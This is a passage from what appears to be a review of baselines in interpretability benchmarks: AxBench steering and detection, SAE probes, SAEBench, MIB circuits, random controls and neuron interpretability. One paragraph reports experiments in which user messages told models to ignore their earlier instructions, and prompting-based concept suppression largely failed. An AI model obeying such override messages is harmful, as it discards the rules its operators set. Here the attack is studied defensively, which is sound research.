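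Prompting's average lead over LoReFT comes almost entirely from the 9B model. The two methods score nearly the same on the 2B model. Prompting's score is about 50% higher on the 9B model than on the 2B model, while LoReFT's hardly changes. This is probably because larger models are better at following instructions.

### Detection and the bag of words

The next table sets each method's average detection score beside its average steering score.

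| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, feature chosen from labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | – |
| Trained steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The bag-of-words classifier labels a text based only on which words it contains. It has no access to Gemma's activations, yet it scores 0.914. Difference in means, the best method, scores only 0.028 higher.

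This result reflects the test more than the methods. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples from prompts, and a language model told to write about apple trees will probably use words like "apple" and "orchard", so counting those words is enough to recognise the text. FormBench, the patent search benchmark, has much the same problem with its machine-written questions. The other AxBench methods may do more than count words, but their scores on texts like these don't show whether they have picked up the meaning of a passage or only its vocabulary. Somebody who wants to detect deception, for instance, can't rely on telltale words, so a score of 0.94 on AxBench is little evidence that a method would work for that purpose.

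Stanford NLP's public code for *AxBench* also includes a version of the detection task with 100 texts that lack the concept for every text that contains it. This is closer to real use, where most concepts are rare, but the examples are still synthetic.

The bag of words is a control. Without it, a reader would see several methods score above 0.9 and might conclude that they detect the model's internal representation of a concept very well.

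The bag of words learned from 144 labelled texts per concept, while the plain SAE learned from none. A fairer comparison is with the SAE version that used those texts to pick its feature. That version scored 0.917 on average, essentially tying with the bag of words, and each method scored higher in two of the four settings.

The SAE is the same in both rows, so the rise from 0.695 to 0.917 comes only from choosing different features. The dictionary usually contained a good detector for the concept, but Neuronpedia's description often belonged to a worse one. Some of the plain SAE's poor detection score is therefore due to labelling. Choosing better detectors didn't improve steering, where the score went from 0.165 to 0.157.

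### Features that detect and features that steer

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) offers the explanation that some features mostly respond to the model's input, others mostly affect its output, and few do both. A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 responds strongly to the word "primary". Strengthening it has no visible effect at first, then makes the model repeat "school school school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 that promotes the word "hair" hardly responds to that word, but strengthening it produces a normal sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

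Neuronpedia's descriptions are based on the texts that activate a feature, so they can't be used to distinguish these two kinds. Arad and colleagues instead compute an output score for each feature. They first pass the feature's direction through the part of the model that turns activations into tokens, to find the 20 tokens it should promote. Then they give the model a neutral opening ("In my experience,"), strengthen the feature, and measure how much more likely the highest-ranked of those tokens becomes. This takes one run of the model and no labelled data.

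Features with high output scores steered better. The steered texts contained an average of about 0.5 to 0.6 expected tokens without any filter, and 1.1 to 1.4 with the strictest filter. In a useful control, removing the same number of features at random had no significant effect. The test is somewhat circular, though, because the same 20 tokens serve both to choose the features and to measure success.

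AxBench avoids this circularity because its judge checks for the described concept rather than particular tokens. Arad and colleagues reran the SAE test on the 9B model and took the other scores from the original paper.

| Steering score, 9B model | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with the strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
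| ReFT-r1, original AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, original AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, original AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. But the score had already risen in their rerun, before they filtered anything. The rerun accounts for 0.247 of the total gain of 0.330 at layer 31, or about three quarters, and for 29% of the gain at layer 20.

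Arad and colleagues suggest that the rerun scored higher because they drew different instructions or because language model judges are unstable. They also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o-mini. A less obvious difference is the order of the arithmetic. AxBench computes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages the results, while Arad and colleagues first average each of the three ratings over a concept's five test answers and then take the harmonic mean.

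Suppose a concept has two fluent test answers, one that is all about the concept but ignores the instruction, and another that follows the instruction but never mentions the concept.

| | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Answer 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average of the ratings | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |

AxBench would score this concept 0, and the other method gives it 1.2. Averaging first can never lower the result, because the harmonic mean is a concave function. So the rerun scores probably shouldn't be compared with the original ones. Within the rerun, where the comparison is sound, the filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31.

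Even that gain needs some care. AxBench pairs each concept with one feature, so removing a feature removes its concept from the test. In the earlier sample of features from all layers, a much looser filter already removed about 60% of them. The filtered SAE score covers only the concepts that survived, while the scores for ReFT-r1 and LoRA cover all of them. Some of the surviving concepts may be easier for every method. A search engine's average would also rise if its developers left out the queries it handles badly. To somebody who needs to steer towards one of the missing concepts, the filter only gives a warning that this feature won't work. (That is worth something, since they can then use another method.)

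The paper's claim that the filtered SAE reaches 90.7% of the best representation-based method's score at layer 20 is too generous. That percentage matches a comparison with LoRA, which scored 0.602, but ReFT-r1 scored 0.630, and the filtered SAE reaches 86.7% of that.

Other work supports the idea that the choice of feature matters. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models and ranked them by how interpretable their features were and by how well they steered on AxBench. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was only 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the common practice of picking the features most strongly statistically associated with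 a behaviour is not the best way to steer either.

The cleanest evidence may come from a master's thesis, Gerlach's *SAELogits*, which selects several features characteristic of a concept, checks their meaning and adds up their directions. Its *Results* section reports a score of 0.351 on layer 31 of the 9B model, with 500 concepts and the usual GPT-4o-mini judge. This score is two and a half times the original SAE score (0.140) and more than twice that of difference in means (0.158), but it is below ReFT-r1 (0.401) and about a third of the score for prompting (1.072).

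### Labels from Stack Exchange

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replaced Neuronpedia's descriptions, which they suspected were at fault, with labels written by people. The labels were topic tags, such as "baseball", that users add to their posts on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites. They took posts from 11 of these sites, including cooking, law and physics, and looked for SAE features that fire on posts with a given tag and not on others.

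For each feature and post, they compute the share of tokens on which the feature is active. If that share is above some threshold, the feature predicts the tag. They rate each match with a version of the F1 score,

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+c\cdot FP+FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of posts correctly matched to the tag, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of misses. In the ordinary F1 score, $c$ is 1. Here it depends on how common the tag is, and for a tag on 1% of posts their setting makes $c$ about 10, so a false alarm costs ten times as much as a miss. This favours features that fire almost exclusively on the topic. They then drop tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with a low output score (the measure from Arad and colleagues), and keep the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

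With these labels, SAE steering on the 9B model came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several of the sites, but it did not match prompting. The paper's subtitle includes the claim that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", but the claim in its text is more careful, that their performance is close to LoRA and not fully competitive with prompting.

Differences in the evaluation, including the choice of steering strength, explain little of the gain over the original test. AxBench chose the strength separately for each concept, so Jørgensen and Hansen seem to have misread it when they write that it used a single strength for all features. They did choose the strength for each feature more carefully, with 20 instructions per feature instead of ten and repeated splits into tuning and test sets. But when they put 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels through the same evaluation, those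 features scored about as badly as in the original paper.

The choice of concepts explains more. AxBench starts with a concept and measures how well the SAE can steer towards it. Jørgensen and Hansen start with an SAE of about 131,000 features and look for concepts that it represents well, keeping 50 at a time. Their results show that an SAE contains some features that steer well and that researchers can find them with labelled data, but not that an SAE will have a good feature for whatever concept a user needs.

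The new concepts were also easier. Prompting scored higher on them than on the Neuronpedia descriptions, which the researchers suggest may be because Gemma interprets a simple tag like "baseball" better. LoRA's score comes from the original, harder concepts, so the claim that the SAE nearly matches LoRA rests on two different tests. LoRA might well have scored higher on the easier concepts. LoRA also wasn't the strongest fine-tuning baseline on the 9B model, where LoReFT scored 0.777 and 0.764.

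SAEs are attractive partly because they learn without labels. Once a researcher has thousands of tagged posts, the obvious alternative to an SAE is to compute a difference in means from those posts or train LoRA on them. Jørgensen and Hansen used AxBench's published scores for those methods, so their experiment doesn't show whether the SAE made better use of the labels than a method that needs no SAE.

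They did run some good checks. They tuned their procedure on one layer and seven of the sites, and it also worked on the other layer and the remaining four sites. Features that the procedure selected steered better than random ones even with the old Neuronpedia descriptions, so simpler labels don't fully explain the improvement. Removing the output score made little difference, so features chosen only for detecting a human-made label often steered towards it as well. This is a bit surprising because choosing features by detection hadn't helped steering in AxBench. The synthetic texts may be part of the reason, but nobody has tested this directly. The procedure didn't work well on Llama 3.1 8B, the one other model they tried.

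Some of the SAE's zeros may be the judge's mistakes. When a "Spain" feature made Gemma write a code comment in Spanish, the judge gave 0 for the concept. In a small trial, Danish students rated some answers more generously than GPT-4o-mini did, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one kind of steering over another.

### Is prompting a fair baseline?

Jørgensen and Hansen also object that prompting "can seem unfair" as a baseline, because the developers trained Gemma to follow instructions. They used an enormous amount of data and computation to make prompts work, but made no comparable effort to make the model respond sensibly when someone changes its activations partway through processing, and such activations never occurred in training. In Jørgensen and Hansen's view, steering is a kind of controlled damage. Their own results fit this view, because their SAE features scored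 nearly as well as prompting on the concept rating alone, and most of the remaining gap came from answers that ignored the instruction or read badly.

This explains why prompting wins, but prompting is still a reasonable baseline for somebody who wants to control a chatbot. That person already has a model that follows instructions, and can write a prompt in a minute. If a new method gives worse results and takes more work, the reason doesn't matter much to them. Jørgensen and Hansen accept that the comparison is important for most practical uses. In one respect, the comparison favoured the activation methods. They were tested at several strengths for each concept and the best was kept, while prompting had one attempt with one machine-written prompt. Unequal tuning gives the same kind of advantage in recommender evaluation.

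The objection is stronger when the purpose is to understand a feature rather than to control the model. Strengthening a feature is a good experiment for finding out whether it represents baseball inside the model, whereas prompting the model about baseball wouldn't test the feature. The right comparison is a random control, such as strengthening a random feature or direction.

*Position* (2025) defends SAEs on related grounds. It argues that the negative results, including AxBench's, concern acting on concepts people can already name, while SAEs are good at discovering concepts nobody has thought of. AxBench can't test whether SAEs are good at discovery, because it gives every method the name of the concept. A user who can name a concept can also put it in a prompt or collect examples of it. But by defending SAEs this way, *Position* gives up the claim that they are a good way to steer, which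 is what AxBench tested.

Prompting does badly when users tell the model to ignore its instructions. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the AxBench researchers, tested ways to keep models from producing a given concept. In ordinary use, prompting did this better than the paper's best steering vector, scoring 1.258 against 1.031 on the 27B version of Gemma 3. Another test added user messages that told the model to ignore its earlier instructions. It used 20 simple rules, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the ordinary ones. Prompting scored 0.275 when the rule came before the user's message and 0.135 when it came after, while the steering vector scored 0.734.

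The larger models were more vulnerable to this attack, apparently because they also follow the attacker's instructions better. So the same training that gives prompting its advantage on AxBench becomes a weakness when the user is hostile. This case is important for safety work, and a benchmark with only cooperative users would miss it. However, the experiment used steering vectors from supervised training rather than from SAEs, so the result supports activation steering in general but not SAEs in particular.

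### Weak baselines inside AxBench

The same follow-up showed that one baseline in the original benchmark was very weak. AxBench included a steering vector trained directly on the labelled texts, and its average steering score was 0.026, the lowest of any method mentioned so far. Wu, Yu and colleagues trained a similar vector with the same basic objective, but tried 72 configurations and varied the steering strength during training. Their vector scored 0.663, 0.568, 0.788 and 0.580 in the four settings, an average of 0.650.

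That is 25 times the original score and higher than the 0.543 of ReFT-r1, the method AxBench introduced, though nobody had retuned ReFT-r1 in the same way. Readers of the original paper could reasonably have thought that ReFT-r1 was far better than simply training a vector. This resembles what happened with BM25 on BrowseComp-Plus, and here too some of the benchmark's own makers found the problem within months.

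LoRA may have had room to improve as well. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained it on the 2B model with four learning rates per concept and reached 0.914, whereas the AxBench scores were about 0.64. But that experiment used shorter answers and different instructions, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Wu, Yu and colleagues tuned LoRA on the 9B model and got roughly the original scores.

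Stronger baselines make the SAEs' original scores look worse and raise the standard for the improved versions. An SAE that scores about 0.6 at layer 20 of the 9B model matches the LoRA baseline from January 2025, but by May the same group had a steering vector that scored 0.892 at the same layer.

The public leaderboard needs careful reading too, because a built-in baseline only helps if the other methods are tested the same way. Anyone can submit a method to Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*, which also ranks steering methods. In the April 2026 copy, HyperSteer, a network that generates a steering vector from a description of the concept, is first with an average of 0.917, ahead of prompting's 0.894. But HyperSteer has results in only two of the four settings, and prompting averages 0.903 on those two. HyperSteer was also trained on these concepts. On new concepts it scored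 0.608 and 0.934, below prompting's 0.762 and 1.091, and *HyperSteer* (2025) reports that the method falls slightly behind prompting. The filtered SAE from Arad and colleagues is fifth with 0.508, but it was scored by a different judge, with a more generous way of averaging, on fewer concepts.

### Newer models and a method that beats prompting

Prompting kept its lead on newer and larger models. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested 100 concepts on Gemma 3, which came out in 2025.

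| Steering score | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Steering vector, new training method | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| Steering vector, ordinary training | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| LoRA, new training method | 0.950 | 0.982 |

These scores are higher than those for Gemma 2 partly because the test allowed answers of up to 768 tokens instead of 128. The best steering vector reached 83% of prompting's score on the 12B model and 82% on the 27B model. The experiment included no SAEs, so it does not directly show whether their position has changed. Even the 27B model is small by 2026 standards. If prompting gains from better instruction following, its lead could be larger on the models that most people use.

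In May 2026, however, a learned method overtook prompting on Gemma 2. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) argued that adding one fixed vector everywhere is too crude. Their method, FLAS, uses a small network that takes a description of the concept as input and changes the activations in three steps. Each step depends on the result of the previous one, and the change can differ from word to word. On concepts outside its training data, FLAS scored 1.015 on the 2B model, compared with 0.762 for prompting. On the 9B model, FLAS scored 1.113 and prompting scored 1.091.

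The first lead is large, but the second could easily be chance, because even on the 2B model the 95% confidence interval for FLAS is about ±0.046. FLAS also reached 0.960 on Qwen3-4B, a newer model from Alibaba, so it isn't limited to Gemma.

This is a success for activation steering but not for SAEs, because FLAS doesn't use an SAE dictionary. Its network has 97.6 million trainable parameters on the 2B model, and it needs a lot of training examples. When Jin and colleagues trained it on fewer concepts, it passed prompting only somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts, and the final version used about 16,000. Prompting needed no training examples, although it relied on the instruction training that Google had already done.

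## 2024 to 2026: baselines in other interpretability and safety tests

Prompting is a baseline for SAEs only when they are used for steering. Researchers also use SAEs to detect concepts, trace a computation through a model and find out what its parts represent, and these uses have simple baselines of their own. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tests whether SAE features make better probes. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) is a suite of tests that mostly compares SAEs with each other. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger et al., 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers many kinds of methods. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with partly random ones. In safety testing, *Safetywashing* (2024) compares safety scores with general capability.

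| Test | Baselines | Tuning | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Five ordinary classifiers on the raw activations | Ten settings each, chosen on validation data | SAE probes added nothing on average |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Older SAE designs; single entries of the activation vector | Three dictionary sizes, many levels of sparsity | All SAEs beat single entries, but other baselines beat SAEs on several tasks |
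| Mueller and colleagues | Random circuits; raw activation entries; principal components | Selection learned on separate training data | SAE features did no better than raw entries |
| *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* | SAEs with random parts | Two kinds of random start, the better one used | Trained SAEs significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons |
| *Safetywashing* | General capability | None | Many safety scores closely follow capability |

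For each of the five tests, its designers also ran the baselines. MIB also accepts outside entries on two public leaderboards with a hidden test set.

### SAE probes on 113 datasets

There was a decent reason to expect SAEs to help with probing. An activation vector has thousands of entries, so a probe trained on twenty sentences has many possible weightings that fit those sentences but fail on new ones. If the concept already has its own SAE feature, the probe has much less to learn.

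Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether ChatGPT wrote a text. They ran each text through the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and recorded the activations at the last token. To build an SAE probe, they fitted a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. The baselines, which used the whole activation vector, were logistic regression, logistic regression on a compressed version of the vector, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

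To compare them, the group imagined a researcher who tries several methods, picks the one with the best validation score and reports its score on separate test data. They ran this procedure once with only the five baselines and once with SAE probes added as options.

The procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score went down slightly. An extra option can lower the score because validation scores contain random error. Suppose the best baseline's true AUROC is 0.90, the SAE probe's is 0.88, and each validation score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The SAE probe will look better about 24% of the time, and choosing it will lower the true AUROC by 0.02 each time.

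The group then tried conditions in which SAEs should have had a larger advantage. They cut the training data to as few as two texts, made one class as rare as 5%, flipped up to half the labels, and tested on texts that differed from the training data. SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain in any of these conditions.

A feature for "living room" detected the phrase in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When the group translated the test sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature doesn't fire on the French phrase at all. The feature's description was accurate for English but included no warning about other languages.

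The design has small biases in both directions. The group chose layer 20 because the baselines did best there, and used five kinds of classifier with the baselines but only one with the SAEs. However, they selected the SAEs by their average test scores, which favors the SAEs.

### A stronger baseline for whole passages

Bricken and others reported in 2024 that probes trained on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did slightly better than probes trained on raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the baseline was too weak, because the earlier experiment had reduced the raw activations in the same way as the SAE features, by keeping only the highest value of each dimension anywhere in the text.

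That sounds fair, but it suits only the SAE. A feature is zero most of the time, so its highest value shows whether the concept came up anywhere. A single entry of the activation vector usually has no meaning of its own, so the highest value of each entry, taken from different words, gives a jumble. (The recommender papers that gave every model vectors of 64 numbers made a similar mistake.)

The group trained a better baseline that learns which words to look at. With $\mathbf{x}_t$ for the activations at token $t$, its score for a text is

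$$\sum_t a_t\,(\mathbf{x}_t\cdot\mathbf{v}),\qquad a_t=\frac{e^{\mathbf{x}_t\cdot\mathbf{q}}}{\sum_s e^{\mathbf{x}_s\cdot\mathbf{q}}}$$

The vector $\mathbf{v}$ is an ordinary probe, and $\mathbf{q}$ determines how much weight each token gets. If a text mentions baseball only in its first sentence, the probe can put nearly all the weight there.

When the SAE probes and the baseline both used last-token activations, the SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. Their win rate rose to 19.6% when only they could use the whole text, then fell to 8.7% when the baseline had its own way of using the whole text. Someone who stopped at the second experiment would have reported a ninefold improvement in win rate. The percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper describes a sample of 60, so the final drop may come from only five datasets.

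SAEs also seemed useful for finding faults in data. One feature that fires on ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a standard grammar dataset, and many of those labels looked wrong. Three language models voting on 1,000 sentences disagreed with 25% of the labels. But when the researchers checked, logistic regression also picked out sentences with bad labels. The single feature did considerably better than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, but the two were about equally accurate overall, so the feature must have made more mistakes on the correctly labelled ones.

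Another feature, which fired mostly on full stops, separated ChatGPT's texts from human ones with an AUROC of 0.82. ChatGPT's texts in that dataset usually ended in a full stop, while the human ones more often ended in a space. Logistic regression also revealed this pattern. A probe could therefore do well on this dataset without detecting anything about how machines write, much as the bag of words did on AxBench. The SAE did have a practical advantage, because Neuronpedia already held descriptions of its features, whereas the researchers had to run the ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens to see what it responded to.

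### One feature against one activation entry

SAEBench includes a test that compares a probe limited to one SAE feature with a probe limited to one entry of the activation vector. On layer 12 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the single-entry baseline scored 0.65, and every SAE scored significantly higher.

This doesn't contradict Kantamneni and colleagues, whose baselines could use the whole vector. If a concept lies along a direction that mixes 500 entries, a full probe can add them up, but any one entry carries little information. An SAE gathers much of that information into one number, which is an achievement for a method meant to produce something people can read. But someone who only wants an accurate detector has no reason to limit the baseline to one entry.

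Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. They mainly disputed other SAE researchers' usual practice of judging a new design by how accurately it rebuilds the activations while using few features at a time. A design called Matryoshka, which learns broad and narrow concepts together, was slightly worse than some others by that standard but clearly better at keeping concepts apart. The original ReLU design was worst at rebuilding activations, yet the largest ReLU SAEs got the best single-feature probing scores when many features were active.

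One reason for the mismatch is feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has a feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "snake". Training favors leaving the first feature off whenever the second is on, because then one fewer feature is active. The S feature then works for almost every S word but fails on "snake". The rebuilt activations are just as good, so only a separate test reveals the failure.

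Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that methods without SAEs beat the SAEs on several of the eight tests. They kept those tests to cover different qualities of an SAE. That is reasonable for choosing between SAEs, but researchers could use the suite to report a large gain over the ReLU design on a task where a simpler method beats both. Recommender researchers had the same problem when they compared neural methods only with other neural methods.

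### Random circuits in MIB

MIB has two tracks. The first evaluates methods for finding circuits, which are the parts of a model and the connections between them that the model uses to perform a particular task. In one task, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

To test a proposed circuit, Mueller and colleagues leave it alone and replace the values everywhere else with values from a different input, such as a sentence with other names. If the model still prefers "Mary", the circuit probably contains what matters. They measure preference as $m$, the difference between the model's scores for the two possible answers, and define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a full model $N$ as

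$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced. If the full model prefers "Mary" by 4 points, the fully replaced one prefers the other answer by 4, and the circuit prefers "Mary" by 2, then $f$ is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75.

A bigger circuit usually has higher faithfulness, so the benchmark tests ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. The score is the area between the faithfulness curve and a perfect value of 1,

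$$\text{CMD}=\int_0^1\lvert 1-f(C_k)\rvert\,dk$$

where $k$ is the share of connections in the circuit. Zero is best. The table gives scores for the Mary and John task.

| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
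| Attribution patching, connections, refined | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The random circuits come from giving every connection a random importance, and the scores are averages over three draws. The largest two sizes are 50% and 100%, and the full model always has a faithfulness of 1. A circuit that recovers nothing at any size up to 50% therefore scores about 0.75 rather than 1, with an area of about 0.5 from the first half and 0.25 from the triangle in the second half. The random scores are all close to 0.75.

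So 0.75 for information flow routes on Gemma 2 is no better than useless, and on Llama 3.1 the method did worse than random. It connects two components when the output of one resembles the input of the other, without testing whether the connection affects the answer. A table with only the real methods would have put it last, and a reader might still have thought that it found part of the circuit. (On most of the benchmark's other tasks it did beat the random circuits.)

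On a small model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit, the most direct method scored below the random control. AUROC here measures how well a method ranks the true connections above the false ones, and guessing should score about 0.5. The three random draws averaged 0.44. Testing connections one at a time by replacing their values scored 0.28, although the other methods were invented partly to approximate it. This may be partly because the group used fewer examples for this method, which is very slow. Another possible reason is that the effect of replacing two connections together can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

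### SAE features and raw activations in MIB

The second track tests whether a method can find where a model stores one particular quantity. When people add 17 and 25, they carry a 1. Suppose a method identifies certain features as holding this carry. The evaluators run the model on 17 + 25, but set those features to the values they have for 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the features do hold the carry, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42.

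For multiple-choice science questions, the quantities were the position of the correct answer and the answer letter itself. The table gives the percentage of interventions that had the predicted effect, averaged over layers.

| Method | Gemma 2, answer | Gemma 2, position | Llama 3.1, answer | Llama 3.1, position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for the quantity | 88 | 76 | 88 | 74 |
| Raw activation entries | 82 | 63 | 85 | 69 |
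| Principal components | 78 | 64 | 84 | 72 |
| SAE features | 70 | 54 | 74 | 55 |

SAE features came last in every column, 9 to 14 percentage points behind the raw entries. On the carry, they did about as well as raw entries in Gemma 2 (32% versus 33%) and worse in Llama 3.1 (38% versus 47%). Bad feature descriptions partly explained weak results in AxBench, but they can't explain these results, because the group used training data to choose the SAE features, as it did for the raw entries and the principal components.

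Raw entries did well in MIB even though single entries did badly in SAEBench, probably because MIB lets a method pick as many entries as it likes, so the method can capture a concept spread over hundreds of them. The SAE's strength is packing a concept into one feature, which MIB's scoring does not reward.

Other researchers have since improved on the published baselines. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods worked well for finding circuits, as did dropping components whose effects were unstable. In the second track, methods that transform the activations with small neural networks made substantial gains. These methods need a random control more than linear methods do, because a flexible enough network might learn to compute the carry from the two numbers instead of finding where the model stores it. Running the same method on a model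 with random weights would help distinguish these two cases.

### Random models and random dictionaries

Researchers often rate SAE features with automated interpretability. A language model describes each feature, as on Neuronpedia, and then uses the description to predict which passages in a new set activate the feature. SAEBench scores the feature by the accuracy of those predictions.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applies such measures to SAEs from language models with random weights and finds that the measures do not separate them from SAEs from trained models. Even a random network turns "otter" and "river" into different vectors, and does so fairly consistently. An SAE could therefore learn a feature for each word, and "the word otter" would be an excellent description of one. That feature would be easy to interpret,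 but it would reflect the input text rather than anything the model had learned to compute.

Comparison with a competing method would not have exposed this. If one SAE design scores 0.85 on a trained model and another scores 0.80, the comparison doesn't show whether an SAE from an untrained model might also score 0.80. Part of the score has nothing to do with training and raises both designs' results equally, and a random control measures that part. The competing method is still needed, because many bad methods are better than random.

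*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* leaves the language model intact and fixes part of the SAE, such as the dictionary directions, at random values while training the rest. Some of the random directions are drawn uniformly from all directions, and others follow the overall spread of the real activations. The comparison covers two layers of Gemma 2 and one of Llama 3, with three training runs for each SAE.

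Fully trained SAEs rebuilt the activations significantly better in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better in 21 of 30 at single-feature probing and in 20 of 30 at causal editing, where changing the features should change the model's behaviour in a particular way. So learning the whole dictionary usually helps, but much more reliably with rebuilding activations than with probing or editing.

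These counts are a poor guide to the size of the gaps. With three runs on each side and equal variation, the test reaches significance once the trained SAE leads by about 1.7 standard deviations, which can be a tiny lead if repeated runs give almost identical scores. With so few runs, the 19 comparisons without a significant difference don't prove that the random parts worked equally well.

### Individual neurons

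SAEs became popular because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. A neuron here is one hidden unit in a model's MLP layers, the blocks that process each token separately. (Mueller and colleagues also use the word for any entry of an activation vector.) The best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so unrelated concepts share neurons. If so, researchers would have to train something like an SAE to separate them.

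If that explanation is wrong, neurons are the obvious baseline for an SAE, because every model already has them and they need no extra training. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the explanation is mostly wrong. Cammarata treats the positive and negative activations of each neuron as separate "poles", and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had rated only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

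The models, the tools and the standard for saying a neuron has a single job all changed between the 1.7% and 90% figures, so the rise doesn't measure one thing over time. Cammarata admits that the number depends on where one sets the thresholds. One neuron responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines, which a strict judge could count as three jobs. Another neuron detected "iy" early in training and later responded to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". That progression makes sense, but the result would look arbitrary to someone who hadn't seen the earlier stages.

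In November, Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, followed with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The model studied uses only some of its MLP blocks, called experts, for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. A language model given a short description of a neuron could also distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.

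Random text is easy to tell apart from text that activates a neuron. If the neuron detects Colorado, hardly any random passage will be about something similar, so passages about Utah or Wyoming would be a harder test. High accuracy can also be misleading when a neuron rarely fires. If it fires on 1% of passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time both on passages that activate it and on passages that don't, only about 16% of the passages the judge picks will activate the neuron.

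The sparsity result came from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, again allowing loss to rise by at most 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold. Both shares are far above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues reported, a figure that excludes an expert that is always on. The new measurements are a good correction to that figure, but they don't test whether the neurons are readable. A model could use many neurons per token that each have a clear meaning.

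Anthropic published related results on November 23. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 fires on questions about the author of the fourth Gospel and about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. These inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the name "John" to the output. Arad and colleagues had found a similar gap between what activates SAE features and how those features affect the output.

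A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled. This figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, because a neuron could add "John" in one text and something unrelated in another without ever adding both at once. Shone and Dunlap also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

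Their second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), is more useful for judging neurons as a baseline because it compares them with other methods on safety tasks. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons using their descriptions, the passages that activate them and what they add to the output. As detectors of harmful text, these neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they did about as well as trained methods.

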